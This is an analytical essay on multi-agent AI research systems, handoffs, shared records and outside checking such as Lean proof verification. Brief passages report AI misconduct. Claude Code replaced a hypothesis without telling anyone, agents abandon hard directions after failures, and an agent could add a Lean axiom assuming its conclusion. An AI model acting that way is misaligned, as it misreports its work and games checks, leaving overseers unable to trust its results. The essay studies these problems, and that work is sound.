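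So an agent that only handled revisions genuinely changed the hypothesis in response to evidence. But its project was easier, since it required no complex model training and Trehan and Chopra had chosen it as the most likely to succeed.

By then they had also changed the pipeline, which at first generated one hypothesis per idea and could revise the whole idea after even a minor coding error. They switched to several hypotheses per idea so that the agents could change one and keep the others. In the data-ordering project, the first version might have given up on ordering altogether because of the faulty script.

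Trehan and Chopra did not run the projects with a single agent for comparison, and four projects are too few to estimate a failure rate. Many of the errors would probably have affected a single agent too. Handoffs did not cause the agents' ignorance of how Dreamer learns, and Claude Code simplified the tree search while it had the code in front of it.

### How finely to divide the stages

Dividing a pipeline into too few or too many stages can cause problems. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a system with 23 stages. A 12-stage prototype gave too many jobs to a single model call, and the poor intermediate results damaged later stages. Versions with more than 30 stages spent too much effort reconstructing context. These are the developers' impressions, without figures, but they count against the idea that fewer handoffs are always better.

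Pipelines also differ in how firmly they fix the hypothesis. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes the AI Scientist, a pipeline from the company Sakana AI. Its experiment stage receives a finished file containing the hypothesis, the task and the measures of success. This makes it harder for an agent to replace the idea without telling anyone, as Claude Code did with the tree search. However, the writing stage receives a model's summary of the experiment journal, and may learn about a faulty test only if the summary mentions it.

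The four-stage system in *FARS* (2026) can write up a negative result as a paper if the experiment clearly tests the hypothesis. This is sensible because suppressing failures would mislead readers. But the false null result in the data-ordering project would appear to meet that condition.

### Six agents with their own research directions

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested Station, a system that divides research by hypothesis. It simulates a scientific community of six agents, three running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. Each agent chooses a research direction, sends instructions for experiments to a coding assistant, and interprets the results. It can also read the assistant's code. The agents exchange messages and publish papers for one another.

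A run lasts 300 "ticks", and every agent acts once per tick. An agent cannot see the other agents' work for its first 20 ticks, and it leaves after at most 150. A successor running on the same model can inherit its name and private notes. Ownership of a research direction may therefore pass from one agent to the next during a run.

Du and Chung added two mechanisms to stop agents from moving to easier questions whenever they ran into trouble. The first is a Supervisor, an agent that stops running experiments after publishing a paper. Every other agent must submit a proposal and commit to its direction for at least 60 ticks. The Supervisor may not suggest directions. If an agent reports a bug or a negative result and asks to switch early, the Supervisor must refuse and tell it to debug the experiment or try another implementation, unless continuing is impossible.

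The second mechanism, Meta Reflection, makes each agent pause every 50 ticks. GPT-5.5 temporarily replaces the agent's usual model and reviews its work from an outside expert's point of view. Its prompt is chosen at random and might be about whether the agent dismissed a whole class of methods after one failed run, or whether it is stuck on a hopeless approach.

To test Station, Du and Chung took the research questions of three recent conference papers and withheld the findings. The first question was whether a network trained to play a box-pushing game forms internal plans. The second was whether a language model's outputs have a simple mathematical structure, known as low-rank structure. The third was how recurrent networks, which process information step by step, remember earlier inputs. Before the runs, Du and Chung divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 items. GPT-5.5 then counted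 how many of these items each system's final report stated and supported. One of the planning paper's authors, who did not know which system had produced each report, agreed with 64 of the 66 judgments in a sample.

They compared Station with two other systems. In OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, a root agent keeps the question and delegates tasks. AI Scientist-v2, a version of Sakana AI's pipeline, works through four research stages and tries many branches of experiments.

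| System | Planning | Low-rank structure | Memory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station, 300 ticks | 75.8% | 70.4% | 41.9% | 62.7% |
| Station, first 100 ticks | 72.4% | 70.4% | 40.7% | 61.2% |
| Codex Multiagent-v2 | 6.1% | 33.3% | 6.7% | 15.4% |
| AI Scientist-v2 with Claude | 19.2% | 32.4% | 0.0% | 17.2% |
| AI Scientist-v2 with Gemini | 18.2% | 32.4% | 11.1% | 20.6% |
| AI Scientist-v2 with GPT | 6.1% | 37.0% | 0.0% | 14.4% |

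On the planning task, the research records suggest that the other systems chose unsuitable things to look for inside the network, and that this early choice spoiled their later analyses. Codex Multiagent-v2 had instructions to challenge its findings and revise failed hypotheses, so a lack of instructions does not explain its result. Six agents that choose separately are less likely to all make the same bad choice, which would support the view that splitting research across agents improves hypothesis revision, but nobody has tested this explanation.

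### Why Station did better

Du and Chung do not attribute Station's lead to dividing the research among independent agents, because the systems also differed in other ways. Station mixed models from three companies, while each run of AI Scientist-v2 relied on one. AI Scientist-v2 did poorly with each company's models, so access to one better model cannot explain the gap. The mixture could still have helped if each model found things that the others missed.

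Differences in computing budget are a less likely explanation. The researchers matched experiment time across systems but not the number of tokens produced. On the planning task, Station produced 7.5 to 9.0 million tokens per run, while Codex Multiagent-v2 produced 3.3 to 4.3 million. But by tick 100, Station had recovered 72.4% of the findings with no more than 3.5 million tokens and less experiment time than any run of the other systems. AI Scientist-v2 with GPT used more tokens than Station's full run and recovered 6.1% of the findings.

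The final reports may have widened the gap. Station used a dedicated agent to combine its findings, and Du and Chung averaged the scores of three reports per run. The grader counted only what appeared in a report, so a system could lose credit for a discovery that its writer left out. After 100 ticks, Station had recovered 25.9% of the findings about how nonlinear networks forget, but after 300 ticks it had recovered only 7.4%. The longer report may have omitted earlier results, or the agents may have rejected them. The drop could also be chance, since there were three runs and they varied widely.

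Du and Chung cannot rule out that the models saw the planning paper in training, because some of the models have knowledge from after its publication. Chung also co-wrote that paper, so the other two tasks are a more independent test. However, all the systems received the same materials, and Station led on every task.

To test the Supervisor and Meta Reflection, the researchers removed both and repeated the planning task three times. Recovery fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. Because they removed both at once, we can't tell which one mattered. The change also took away GPT-5.5's regular advice to agents running on other models, so some of the loss may come from losing a second opinion. But the version without a Supervisor had an extra agent free to do research and still did worse.

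This reduced version still did far better than the best other system, which recovered 19.2%. The two mechanisms therefore account for about a third of Station's lead on this task.

### Does a ban on switching help revision?

The Supervisor limits changes of direction, but an agent may still change its hypothesis within the approved direction. In the data-ordering project, an agent that saw no gain might ask to study learning rates instead. The Supervisor would refuse and tell it to look for a bug, and the agent might then open the log and notice the matching digits. A similar rule could have helped the shadow-evaluation agent that rejected six approaches in fourteen hours.

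A ban can also waste time when the test was sound. In the earlier calculation, 63% of failed tests had no bug, and 92% of the hypotheses in those tests were false. Sixty ticks is a fifth of a run, a long time to spend on a false hypothesis if the direction has nothing else to offer. The Supervisor is also poorly placed to tell sound tests from buggy ones, because its instructions discourage it from spending much time on experiments and code.

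The behavioural evidence mostly shows persistence. Agents stayed with a project for an average of 67.0 ticks with the two mechanisms and 55.5 without them, but a rule against leaving early would almost inevitably have that effect. After 71.7% of the Meta Reflections on the planning task, agents deepened or checked their existing line of research, but there is no comparable figure for agents that had not just reflected. An agent can also deepen a line of research without changing any belief.

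The drop in recovered findings is more informative. Without the two mechanisms, recovery dropped most for findings that required agents to build on earlier discoveries by altering the network's plans. The agents more often kept looking for new concepts inside the network. In one full run, Meta Reflection led an agent to switch from studying how the network represents walls to studying the movable boxes, which had more to do with planning. The switch was a good decision, but it didn't involve a failed prediction.

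Persistence can also prolong poor choices. In the planning paper, one author rated 24 proposals that went beyond the withheld findings and gave 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they were about minor details. The Supervisor would have held agents to these proposals too.

In a separate task, agents studied a result in depth without finding the assumption behind it. The task concerned subliminal learning, in which a "student" model trained on number sequences from a "teacher" model picks up the teacher's preferences, such as a liking for cats. The agents trained the student with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights, and varied the rank, which determines how many weights are added. They found that the preference transferred best at intermediate ranks, investigated why, and found a way to restore the transfer at a high rank.

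Human researchers reported the same pattern at around the same time, which seemed to confirm it. Lawrence Feng then showed that the pattern disappears when the learning rate is tuned separately for each rank and there is enough training data. The apparent effect of rank had depended on an auxiliary assumption about the learning rate. Agreement between the agents and the human researchers was weak evidence because both had missed the same problem. The agents' method of restoring the preference also worked for four other animals, but Du and Chung say its interaction with the learning rate still needs study.

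### Where people closed the loop

*Nature* published papers on two multi-agent systems for biology in May 2026, and both systems depended on people to run experiments. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes six kinds of agent under a supervisor. These agents generate hypotheses, group similar ones, criticise them, rank them through a tournament of debates and refine the best. The last agent writes a proposal for a scientist to review.

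These hypotheses change a good deal, but in response to arguments and published literature. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), Co-Scientist has no step for designing experiments, and laboratory validation happens outside the system. In one project, Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs as treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia. Google Cloud's *Accelerating Scientific Breakthroughs with AI* (2026) reports that cancer specialists reviewed the proposals and selected some for testing, and that experiments on cells supported the predictions.

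Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, left more of the loop to agents. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes its search for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. One agent searched the literature and another evaluated candidate drugs. Robin proposed that helping certain retinal cells clear debris would treat the disease, and people tested ten drugs in the laboratory. A third agent, Finch, analysed the data and found that one drug worked. Robin used the results to propose a second set of drugs, which included a better one, ripasudil. It also requested an experiment on how the first drug acted on the cells.

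Rodriques and colleagues say that Robin proposed all the hypotheses, chose all the experiments and did all the data analysis, while people did the physical work. According to Clinical Laboratory International, human analysts confirmed Finch's conclusions from the same raw data, which is a much stronger check than reading Finch's report.

Robin revised its choice of drug in response to evidence, but it kept the larger hypothesis that helping the cells clear debris would help patients. Experiments on cultured cells could not refute that hypothesis, so the second round was closer to improving a score than to questioning the reason for the search. The treatments still need preclinical and clinical trials, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about both systems. If a trial fails, someone will have to decide whether the drug or the larger hypothesis was wrong.

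### A correct prediction that did not count

In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*, Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues (2026) built a laboratory in which agents also operated the instruments. People assembled the apparatus, described it to the agents and set safety limits. One agent, the principal investigator (PI), chose the question, developed the theory, judged the measurements and delegated the rest. Other agents checked the mathematics on a supercomputer, ran the experiments and passed written reports between them.

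The PI rejected 75 proposals over about 30 hours. The agents proposing ideas worked separately but kept returning to the same few ideas, which made up 52 of the first 56 fresh proposals. A manager agent noticed this and ruled those ideas out, and the next nine proposals covered seven new directions. The Claude agents in Anthropic's experiment had also converged on similar ideas until researchers assigned them different starting points.

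The PI eventually chose a question about defects in diamond whose quantum spins respond to microwave pulses. Each spin responds slightly differently, and the instrument measures only their average. The PI asked how many calibration measurements would be enough to predict the response to any sequence of up to L pulses. It proved that the answer is L² + 1. Three pulses therefore require 10 measurements, whereas the original proposal had shown only that 91 would be enough.

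Success in its first plan for testing this would not have favoured the new theory, because ordinary interpolation between the calibration measurements could have predicted the same values. The PI rejected the plan and designed another, in which the theory predicted a signal and two interpolation methods predicted none. Before collecting data, the PI fixed the accuracy criteria and the controls. Any run that failed a control would count as inconclusive, however well the predictions matched.

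The first run met all ten accuracy criteria but failed two controls. Shifting the phase of every pulse by the same amount changed the signal, when it should have made no difference. The agent running the experiment found that the signal had drifted, rising by 7.6% over the morning and jumping by 2.9% at 11:48, when someone switched on the lights. Two programs had taken turns collecting data in ten-minute blocks, so they had measured different parts of the drift. The agents had probably made the problem worse by replacing the randomised 66-second cycles they originally planned with these longer blocks.

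The PI kept its verdict of "inconclusive". A trial with 30-second blocks failed the controls again, but one that changed the phase within a single program passed. The agents then did a new six-hour run in randomised order, which met all the same acceptance criteria. The signal was 40.0 ± 0.4 thousandths of a weighted photon count, compared with a predicted 39.7 ± 1.3. Interpolation had predicted zero, about 100 standard errors from the measured signal, so luck on a second attempt cannot explain the result.

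This is a strong example of agents refusing to accept a result that agreed with their theory. The physicists at OPERA looked for an error partly because their result was so hard to believe, but these controls would have exposed the drift whatever the result. The PI never handled the raw photon counts, but its protocol required the information it needed to judge the test. A similar control in the data-ordering project would have checked that the evaluation script had loaded two different models, and that check would have failed immediately.

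But the agents revised the test, not the theory, so the example does not show how they would have treated a failed prediction. The rule also left the PI little choice once the controls had failed, so the PI deserves credit mainly for writing the rule in advance. The list of contributions credits Mansouri with analysing the data, although the account of the failed run mentions no human decision. This is also one successful project with no comparison group.

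### What a fair comparison would need

Researchers would need to compare two groups of agents to find out whether separating the stages harms revision. Both groups would have the same models, tools, questions and budgets for reasoning and experiments. In one group, a single agent would follow each hypothesis from start to finish. In the other, different agents would propose the hypothesis, plan the test, run it and interpret the result. Two variations of the second group would separate the effects of information and authority by giving the agent that interprets the result either the full logs or the power to reopen the hypothesis.

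Some of the tests should contain planted faults that leave a clue in the log, and others should be sound, to catch agents that blame every failure on a bug. Researchers could then count how many true hypotheses each group rescued and how many false ones it dropped. They would need these counts because an agent that guesses correctly at the start may write the same final paper as one that corrects a mistake.

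The agents would also have to state their beliefs before and after each result. In experiments by Takahara and Mizoguchi, an ordinary planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on recording a change of belief. It may still have changed its beliefs, but nobody could have traced those changes to particular evidence.

The comparison would have to be fairly large. Suppose single owners rescue 60% of the true hypotheses that a planted fault has hidden, and the divided group rescues 40%. Researchers would need about 97 such cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Trehan and Chopra had four projects, and Du and Chung's test without the two mechanisms had three runs.

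No published study appears to meet these conditions, though several come close. *AutoRL* (2026) compares a team of specialists with a single general agent, using the same model and the same number of training steps. The specialists trained a small language model to 41.58% accuracy, compared with 32.11% for the single agent. But the specialists also had special tools, and both systems were improving a score. Gao and colleagues made a similar comparison on 24 biomedical tasks, which also had scores. Their self-organising group reached an average leaderboard percentile of 74.40, compared with 66.07 for a single agent. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) includes single-agent and generic multi-agent controls, but its specialists work on different parts of a training recipe, such as the data or the architecture, rather than different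 stages of research.

*Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era* (2026) comes closest. Its research tasks come from ten disciplines and run from reading the literature to reporting the results. It keeps the main research model fixed and compares a basic agent with a coordinator and workers, then adds memory. The comparison tests delegation, because the coordinator is in charge of the question throughout.

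*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) may already provide the single-agent half of an experiment comparing one agent with a group. In it, one agent carries each of 100 research tasks through six stages, from the first idea to a review of its own report, and the researchers keep a complete record of its work. Another team could give the same tasks to six copies of the same model, one for each stage, and plant the same faults in the single-agent and six-agent versions.

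## Can a written record carry a hypothesis between agents?

People disagree about dividing research partly because they disagree about whether an owner's knowledge can be written down. If it can, a new agent could take over a hypothesis at any stage and revise it as well as its owner would. Otherwise, every handoff loses some of that knowledge. This also matters for agents that work alone, because on a long project they have to hand work over to themselves.

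### One agent, several contexts

When an agent's context in Station, the simulated research community, is nearly full, at about 300,000 tokens, the system asks the agent for a short summary of its activities. According to Du and Chung, the agent then continues in a fresh context with this summary and some key messages. The private notes that an agent inherits serve a similar purpose. Noesis III, for example, can read the notes that Noesis I and Noesis II left.

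Noesis III may have full authority over a hypothesis that Noesis I proposed, but it has not seen the early experiments. Once a summary replaces its earlier work, Noesis I can no longer see most of them either. How fully an agent owns a hypothesis therefore depends on how much of the earlier work it can still consult.

Most current agents summarise in a similar way. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Codex warns users that repeated summaries can make the model less accurate. A summary typically removes 90% to 99% of the tokens, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), and two summaries of the same history may keep different information.

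Each summary usually builds on the last one. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that later steps treat anything in a summary as established, whether or not it happened. If an agent in the data-ordering project writes "ordering does not help", that sentence could pass from summary to summary long after the scores behind it are gone.

The scores may still be on disk. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) argues that summaries do little harm on most benchmarks because agents can reread their own files. *You don't need long context* (2026) proposes keeping every message in a searchable archive. An agent could then look up the result of one coin toss from a long series, even if its summary left it out. This works well when the agent knows what it is missing, but an agent that doesn't know the digits matter has no reason to search for them.

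### Replaying another agent's steps

Ríos-García and colleagues tested what agents can do with another run's work when they receive it in full. They had agents attempt each task 15 times and chose tasks that the agents solved between 20% and 80% of the time. They then started new attempts partway through old ones. The software copied steps from an earlier run, including the reasoning, into the new agent's history and repeated the tool calls so that the agent resumed from a real state. The agent did not know that the work came from another run.

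Some agents received only the first one or two steps, and others received everything except the last one or two. In routine work, such as building a program to predict the properties of materials, agents given only one or two steps from a successful run did better than agents that started from nothing. Steps from a failed run did little harm.

But in hypothesis-driven tasks, such as identifying a molecule or the metal ions in a solution, giving agents the first steps of a successful run didn't help. Their success rate rose only when they received nearly all of the run. When they received nearly all of a failed run, they succeeded at most 12% of the time.

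The improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because an agent that starts one step from the end of a successful run may only have to submit the answer. The failures are more informative, because those agents had all the evidence the earlier run had collected but seem to have adopted its mistaken reasoning too. In the ion task, however, the repeated tests also used up some of a limited sample, so some agents may have had too little left to recover from the mistake.

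None of these agents worked from a summary. A summary of a whole run includes the conclusion, which the first two steps lack, but omits most of the detail those steps contain. The need for nearly complete traces makes short summaries look unpromising, but a summary might still work if it keeps the few details that matter.

The experiment didn't test a change of model either. In *The Handoff Tax* (2026), a stronger model took over a cheaper model's unfinished web search, with the full trace. It recovered nearly all the quality it would have achieved alone. Discarding the trace and starting over gave slightly better results and cost less.

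### Eight attempts and a 300-character note

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested short notes in 56 small interactive worlds with hidden rules. One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps display the settings the dials need, one button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it. Agents do badly when they don't know the rules, but almost always succeed when given a 300-character statement of them. A short note can therefore contain everything an agent needs, so Liu could check how much of that information the agents included in their own notes.

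Each run consisted of eight attempts at a world, scored from 0 to 5. In one version, a single agent made all eight attempts and kept its whole history. In the other, a relay, eight agents made one attempt each, and each left the next a note of up to 300 characters. All six models learned less in the relay. For four of them, the eighth agent did only about as well as the single agent had on its fourth attempt.

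Two more versions separate the causes. These are GPT-6.1 Sol's scores on the ten worlds where its relay lost the most:

| What the next agent receives | What the writer of the note can see | Average score, attempts 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The full record of all attempts so far | 3.47 |
| The full record of all earlier attempts | No note | 4.29 |
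| Everything, because one agent makes all eight attempts | No note | 4.24 |

New agents that received the full record did as well as the agent that had made every attempt itself, even though the record contained only screens and actions, not the earlier agents' reasoning. So in these worlds, a written record could carry what that agent knew. The comparison covered only ten worlds, so it could have missed a difference of about half a point.

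Compressing the record into 300 characters lowered the score by 0.82 points, and writing each note from the previous note lowered it by a further 1.82. These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because Liu chose the worlds where the relay had done worst, and some of those relays may have been unlucky. Over all 56 worlds, the relay scored 3.77 and the single agent 4.41. Writing the notes from the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64-point gap, so repeated summarising still accounts for most of the loss.

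According to Liu, a rule that takes several attempts to work out begins as observations nobody can interpret yet. The agent writing the record leaves them out because they don't seem important, so the next agent can't compare them with its own. The matching digits are this kind of clue, because a score of 3.412067 means nothing in particular until someone sees it next to an identical score.

Mistakes also tended to carry over from one note to the next. When one of Sol's notes stated a rule wrongly, the next note repeated the mistake 60% of the time and corrected it 16% of the time.

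Liu asked the writers to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed, what they had ruled out and what was still open, but this did not improve the average score, which was 1.57, compared with 1.65 for an ordinary note. Allowing 1,500 characters raised the average to 3.83, probably because the longer notes had room for raw observations. Liu recommends storing the full record outside the context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary.

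The worlds are tiny compared with a research project, and Liu does not claim that losses would be as large in real work. A real project's full record may also be too long for one context window. In the 2021 experiment that Liu adapted, chains of people did about as well as individuals, but those players could pass on a route through the game. Liu changed the starting situation each time, so only the rules were worth passing on.

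### A log of hypotheses and beliefs

*Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that prose summaries also tend to lose track of how an agent reached its conclusions. The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, Takahara and Mizoguchi's software, keeps track of this. The agent first registers a hypothesis with an observation that would test it, a probability, and a written reason for that probability. It then runs a test with its usual tools and attaches the result to the hypothesis as supporting, opposing, or inconclusive evidence.

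When evidence comes from a computation or analysis, the agent must certify that the set-up was adequate and the result valid before it can change the probability. It must also test a hypothesis before refining it or merging it with others. The software adds each action to a permanent log and never overwrites an entry, which avoids the repeated rewriting that caused most of the damage in Liu's relays.

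Takahara and Mizoguchi tried the protocol on three questions about crystal structures. The agent proposed 10 to 20 hypotheses for each question and settled all of them. Evidence moved some from probable to improbable and others the opposite way, but every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended up supported. The agent may have judged these hypotheses well, or it may not have tested them rigorously enough.

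The value of a log of this kind depends on what the agent enters in it. On one question, GPT-5.5 proposed an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run and settled them all, while the older GPT-4.1 proposed four. In one run, GPT-4.1 carried out computations but never attached the results to any hypothesis.

The comparison with an ordinary planning agent measured how the agents spent their steps, not whether the protocol led to more accurate conclusions. Takahara and Mizoguchi did not remove parts of the protocol to see which ones mattered. A single agent kept each log from start to finish, so the experiments don't show whether a new agent could take over partway through.

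The certificate would be the weak point in the data-ordering project. An agent that had missed the matching digits would certify the evaluation in good faith, lower the probability to 0.13 and enter a well-documented refutation of a true hypothesis in the log.

### A causal model that the agent can revise

In *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents recorded their hypotheses as structural causal models, which have an arrow from each cause to its effect and an equation for the effect's strength. In the data-ordering project, an arrow might run from the order of the text to the trained model's error. The equations produce numerical predictions, so when a prediction fails, the agent can look for the arrow or equation responsible.

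The agent keeps several rival causal models, usually about six. In each round, it works out which hidden factors each model would need to explain the results so far, then chooses the experiment on which the models' predictions differ most. It writes down the predictions before running the experiment. It then describes where each model's predictions were wrong and makes the smallest change that would fix them. If adjusting a number or an equation isn't enough, it adds or removes an arrow or a hidden factor. It checks the revised models against all the earlier results and discards any that no longer fit.

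In one simulation, the agent had to work out how three genes affect one another. After four observations it favoured a causal model in which gene B switches gene C on. It then ran experiments for which the competing models predicted different results. One gave a reading of 1.61, where the favoured model predicted 6.69 and a rival in which B suppresses C predicted 0.60. Another gave 115.25, where the favoured model predicted 24.56 and the rival 78.25. After 16 observations the agent switched to the rival, which was correct.

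With a small open-weight model, Qwen3.6, EvoSCM recovered 70% of simulated gene networks without any mistakes, compared with 28% for the benchmark's standard agent. To find out which parts of the design mattered, Zhao and colleagues changed them one at a time on a benchmark of 22 invented physical worlds, using GPT-5.5:

| Version | Score for explaining the physics |
|---|---|
| Full EvoSCM | 75.1% |
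| Free rewriting instead of targeted changes | 70.7% |
| No check of revised versions | 67.1% |
| No predictions written in advance | 63.5% |
| One causal model instead of several rivals | 63.3% |
| Hypotheses in ordinary text | 48.2% |
| Randomly chosen experiments | 47.5% |
| The benchmark's standard agent | 51.6% |

Writing the hypotheses in ordinary text eliminated the entire gain over the standard agent, which is strong evidence that precise records help. But choosing experiments at random eliminated it too, so the record seems to help mainly when the agent uses it to decide what to test.

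Zhao and colleagues also gave finished causal models to a different language model. Qwen3.6 scored 30.7% on the physics benchmark by itself, 48.9% with a causal model it had developed, and 74.0% with one from GPT-5.6 Sol. The last score was close to Sol's own 79.1%. A written record can therefore carry a conclusion from one language model to another with little loss.

But this handoff was easy, much like giving Liu's agents a correct statement of the rules. The investigation was already over, and the scores measured how well Qwen3.6 could explain and predict the physics, not whether it could have found an error in the causal model it received.

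EvoSCM has no step that removes a bad measurement from the evidence. In the data-ordering project, the faulty script would report no gain, and the check against earlier results would tend to eliminate every causal model in which ordering helps, including the true one. An agent could prevent this by including "which model the script loaded" as a cause of the score, but only if it had already thought of that possibility.

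### A record shared by 200 agent runs

Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, connects many agents through a shared record. The company's *Announcing Kosmos* says that limited context restricted how far earlier systems such as Robin could take an investigation. *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) reports that several drug companies now use the system.

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name, to which a scientist gives a dataset and a research objective. In each cycle, agents carry out up to ten data analyses and literature searches. Kosmos adds summaries of their results to a structured store, called a "world model", and then uses it to choose the next tasks. After up to 12 hours and about 200 agent runs, it writes three or four reports, in which every statement cites either a publication or the notebook that contains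 the analysis.

Scientists checked 102 statements from three reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for those from the literature, but only 57.9% for those that interpreted or combined findings. These percentages imply that only 19 statements interpreted or combined findings and that 11 of them were accurate, so the true rate for such statements could plausibly be below 40% or above 75%.

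Summaries may lower accuracy by leaving out qualifications that an interpretation needs, but interpreting several findings is also harder than reporting one, even with every detail available. None of these checks compared Kosmos with a version that lacked the world model, so they can't separate the two explanations. ARIA's *Can an AI scientist really discover knowledge* describes a system that assigns theory, experiments and record-keeping to separate roles, partly so that researchers can distinguish poor hypotheses or weak execution from information lost in summaries.

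One Kosmos run shows how omitting a qualification from the record could matter. Kosmos was investigating why cooling protects the brains of mice, and concluded that the cells were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It ruled out the alternative, that the cells were making new nucleotides, because the measurements were not strongly correlated. Mitchener and colleagues note that the data contained only the amount of each substance, not how fast the cells were producing it, so the alternative remained possible. If the shared record contained only "new production ruled out", later agents would have little reason to reconsider it. To discover the limitation, they would have to follow the link to the notebook.

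### Two records of the same failed test

A good record for the data-ordering project has to work even if its writer missed the clue. Suppose the agent that ran the evaluation noticed nothing wrong and left one of these two records for its successor:

| Entry | Record that hides the bug | Record that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Putting easy text first helps a small model learn | Putting easy text first helps a small model learn |
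| Prediction | The ordered model will make smaller errors | The ordered model will make smaller errors |
| Result | No improvement: 3.41 for both models | Ordered 3.412067, shuffled 3.412067 (copied by software) |
| Files loaded | Ordered and shuffled models | shuffled_final, shuffled_final (copied by software) |
| Checks | Evaluation valid | Script finished without errors; nobody has confirmed that it loaded two different models |
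| Sources | Summary of the evaluation | Full log, script and both trained models |
| Verdict | Refuted, probability 0.13 | Refuted, probability 0.13 |
| Next step | Test learning rates | Test learning rates |

The two records have the same headings and contain the same wrong verdict. A successor reading the first could only accept the verdict or repeat the evaluation, probably with the same faulty script. A successor reading the second could notice the digits or the repeated file name, discard the test and return the probability to 0.60. The writer didn't need to understand either clue, because software copied both into the record.

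Another agent could still spoil the second record by summarising it. "Nobody has confirmed that it loaded two different models" might become "the evaluation could be double-checked". *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested changes of this kind in 120 handoffs where a summary left a later agent to handle a required approval. In a model's audit, 28.3% of the handoffs had lost part of the original restriction. The audit found no such losses when agents received the restriction directly.

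Passing on everything has drawbacks too. *Handoff Debt* (2026) studied coding agents that took over interrupted tasks and found that full traces saved them from repeating work but were long and noisy. Successors working from notes sometimes trusted their predecessor's interpretation too much. A short record with links to the full log is a sensible compromise, but successors may not open the log. The evaluation agents in Trehan and Chopra's pipeline could open the raw logs and relied on summaries instead. A scaffold could put the raw output of a failed test into the successor's context before the successor accepts the verdict. In the data-ordering project, that would add only a few lines.

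## Can outside checking replace an owner?

A good record of a failed test is useful only if somebody looks for mistakes in it, and an outside reviewer could do that as well as a successor. If reviewers caught every error, it wouldn't matter that no single agent had followed the hypothesis from first guess to final claim. People who favour ownership object that a reviewer can confirm a step was correct without knowing whether it was the right step to take. The case for outside review is strongest in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof.

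### Proofs that nobody has to follow

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. A group can therefore divide a theorem into many smaller results, give each to a different person or agent, and combine the proofs, confident that each one is correct (Quanta Magazine, *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, 2026).

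In Hardwig's chain of experts, D could not check claim m because only A had seen the evidence for it. With Lean, D can have a computer check m without asking A. Lean also eases the Duhem problem, since a failed check points to the step that doesn't follow, whereas after a failed experiment the researcher has to work out what went wrong.

Large groups of agents have proved major results, using Lean to check the proofs. One result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of those zeros, and that an unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2%.

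A Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic内部神秘模型在黎曼猜想上取得突破*, describes how Claude organised its work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude first tried 650 ideas, which all failed. The employee who had set the problem told it to try again. Claude then divided the work by delegation, spending a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which tested ideas against known zeros thousands of times and reviewed one another's work. The employee was not a mathematician and couldn't judge the mathematics but, like Station's Supervisor, kept the agent from giving up early.

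In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that the agents found the proof in 88 hours and took another 17 to write and check it in Lean.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, released on 20 November 2026, seems to have depended more on an owner. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided Claude through months of repeated attempts. Towards the end, Claude went well beyond Alpöge, who released the proof before mastering much of its mathematics. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper.

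Nobody could vouch for the whole proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in the way Kukla, Huebner and Winsberg wanted, but other mathematicians established within a day that it was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and two independent tools confirmed that it proved the intended statement. An agent could cheat by adding an axiom that assumes the conclusion, so Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also checked that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

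The kernel is also software and could have a bug. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that mathematicians run important proofs through several separately written checkers, hoping that a bug in one will be absent from the others. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof come with a proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

### What Lean does not check

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. A careless Lean version that allows a, b and c to be zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

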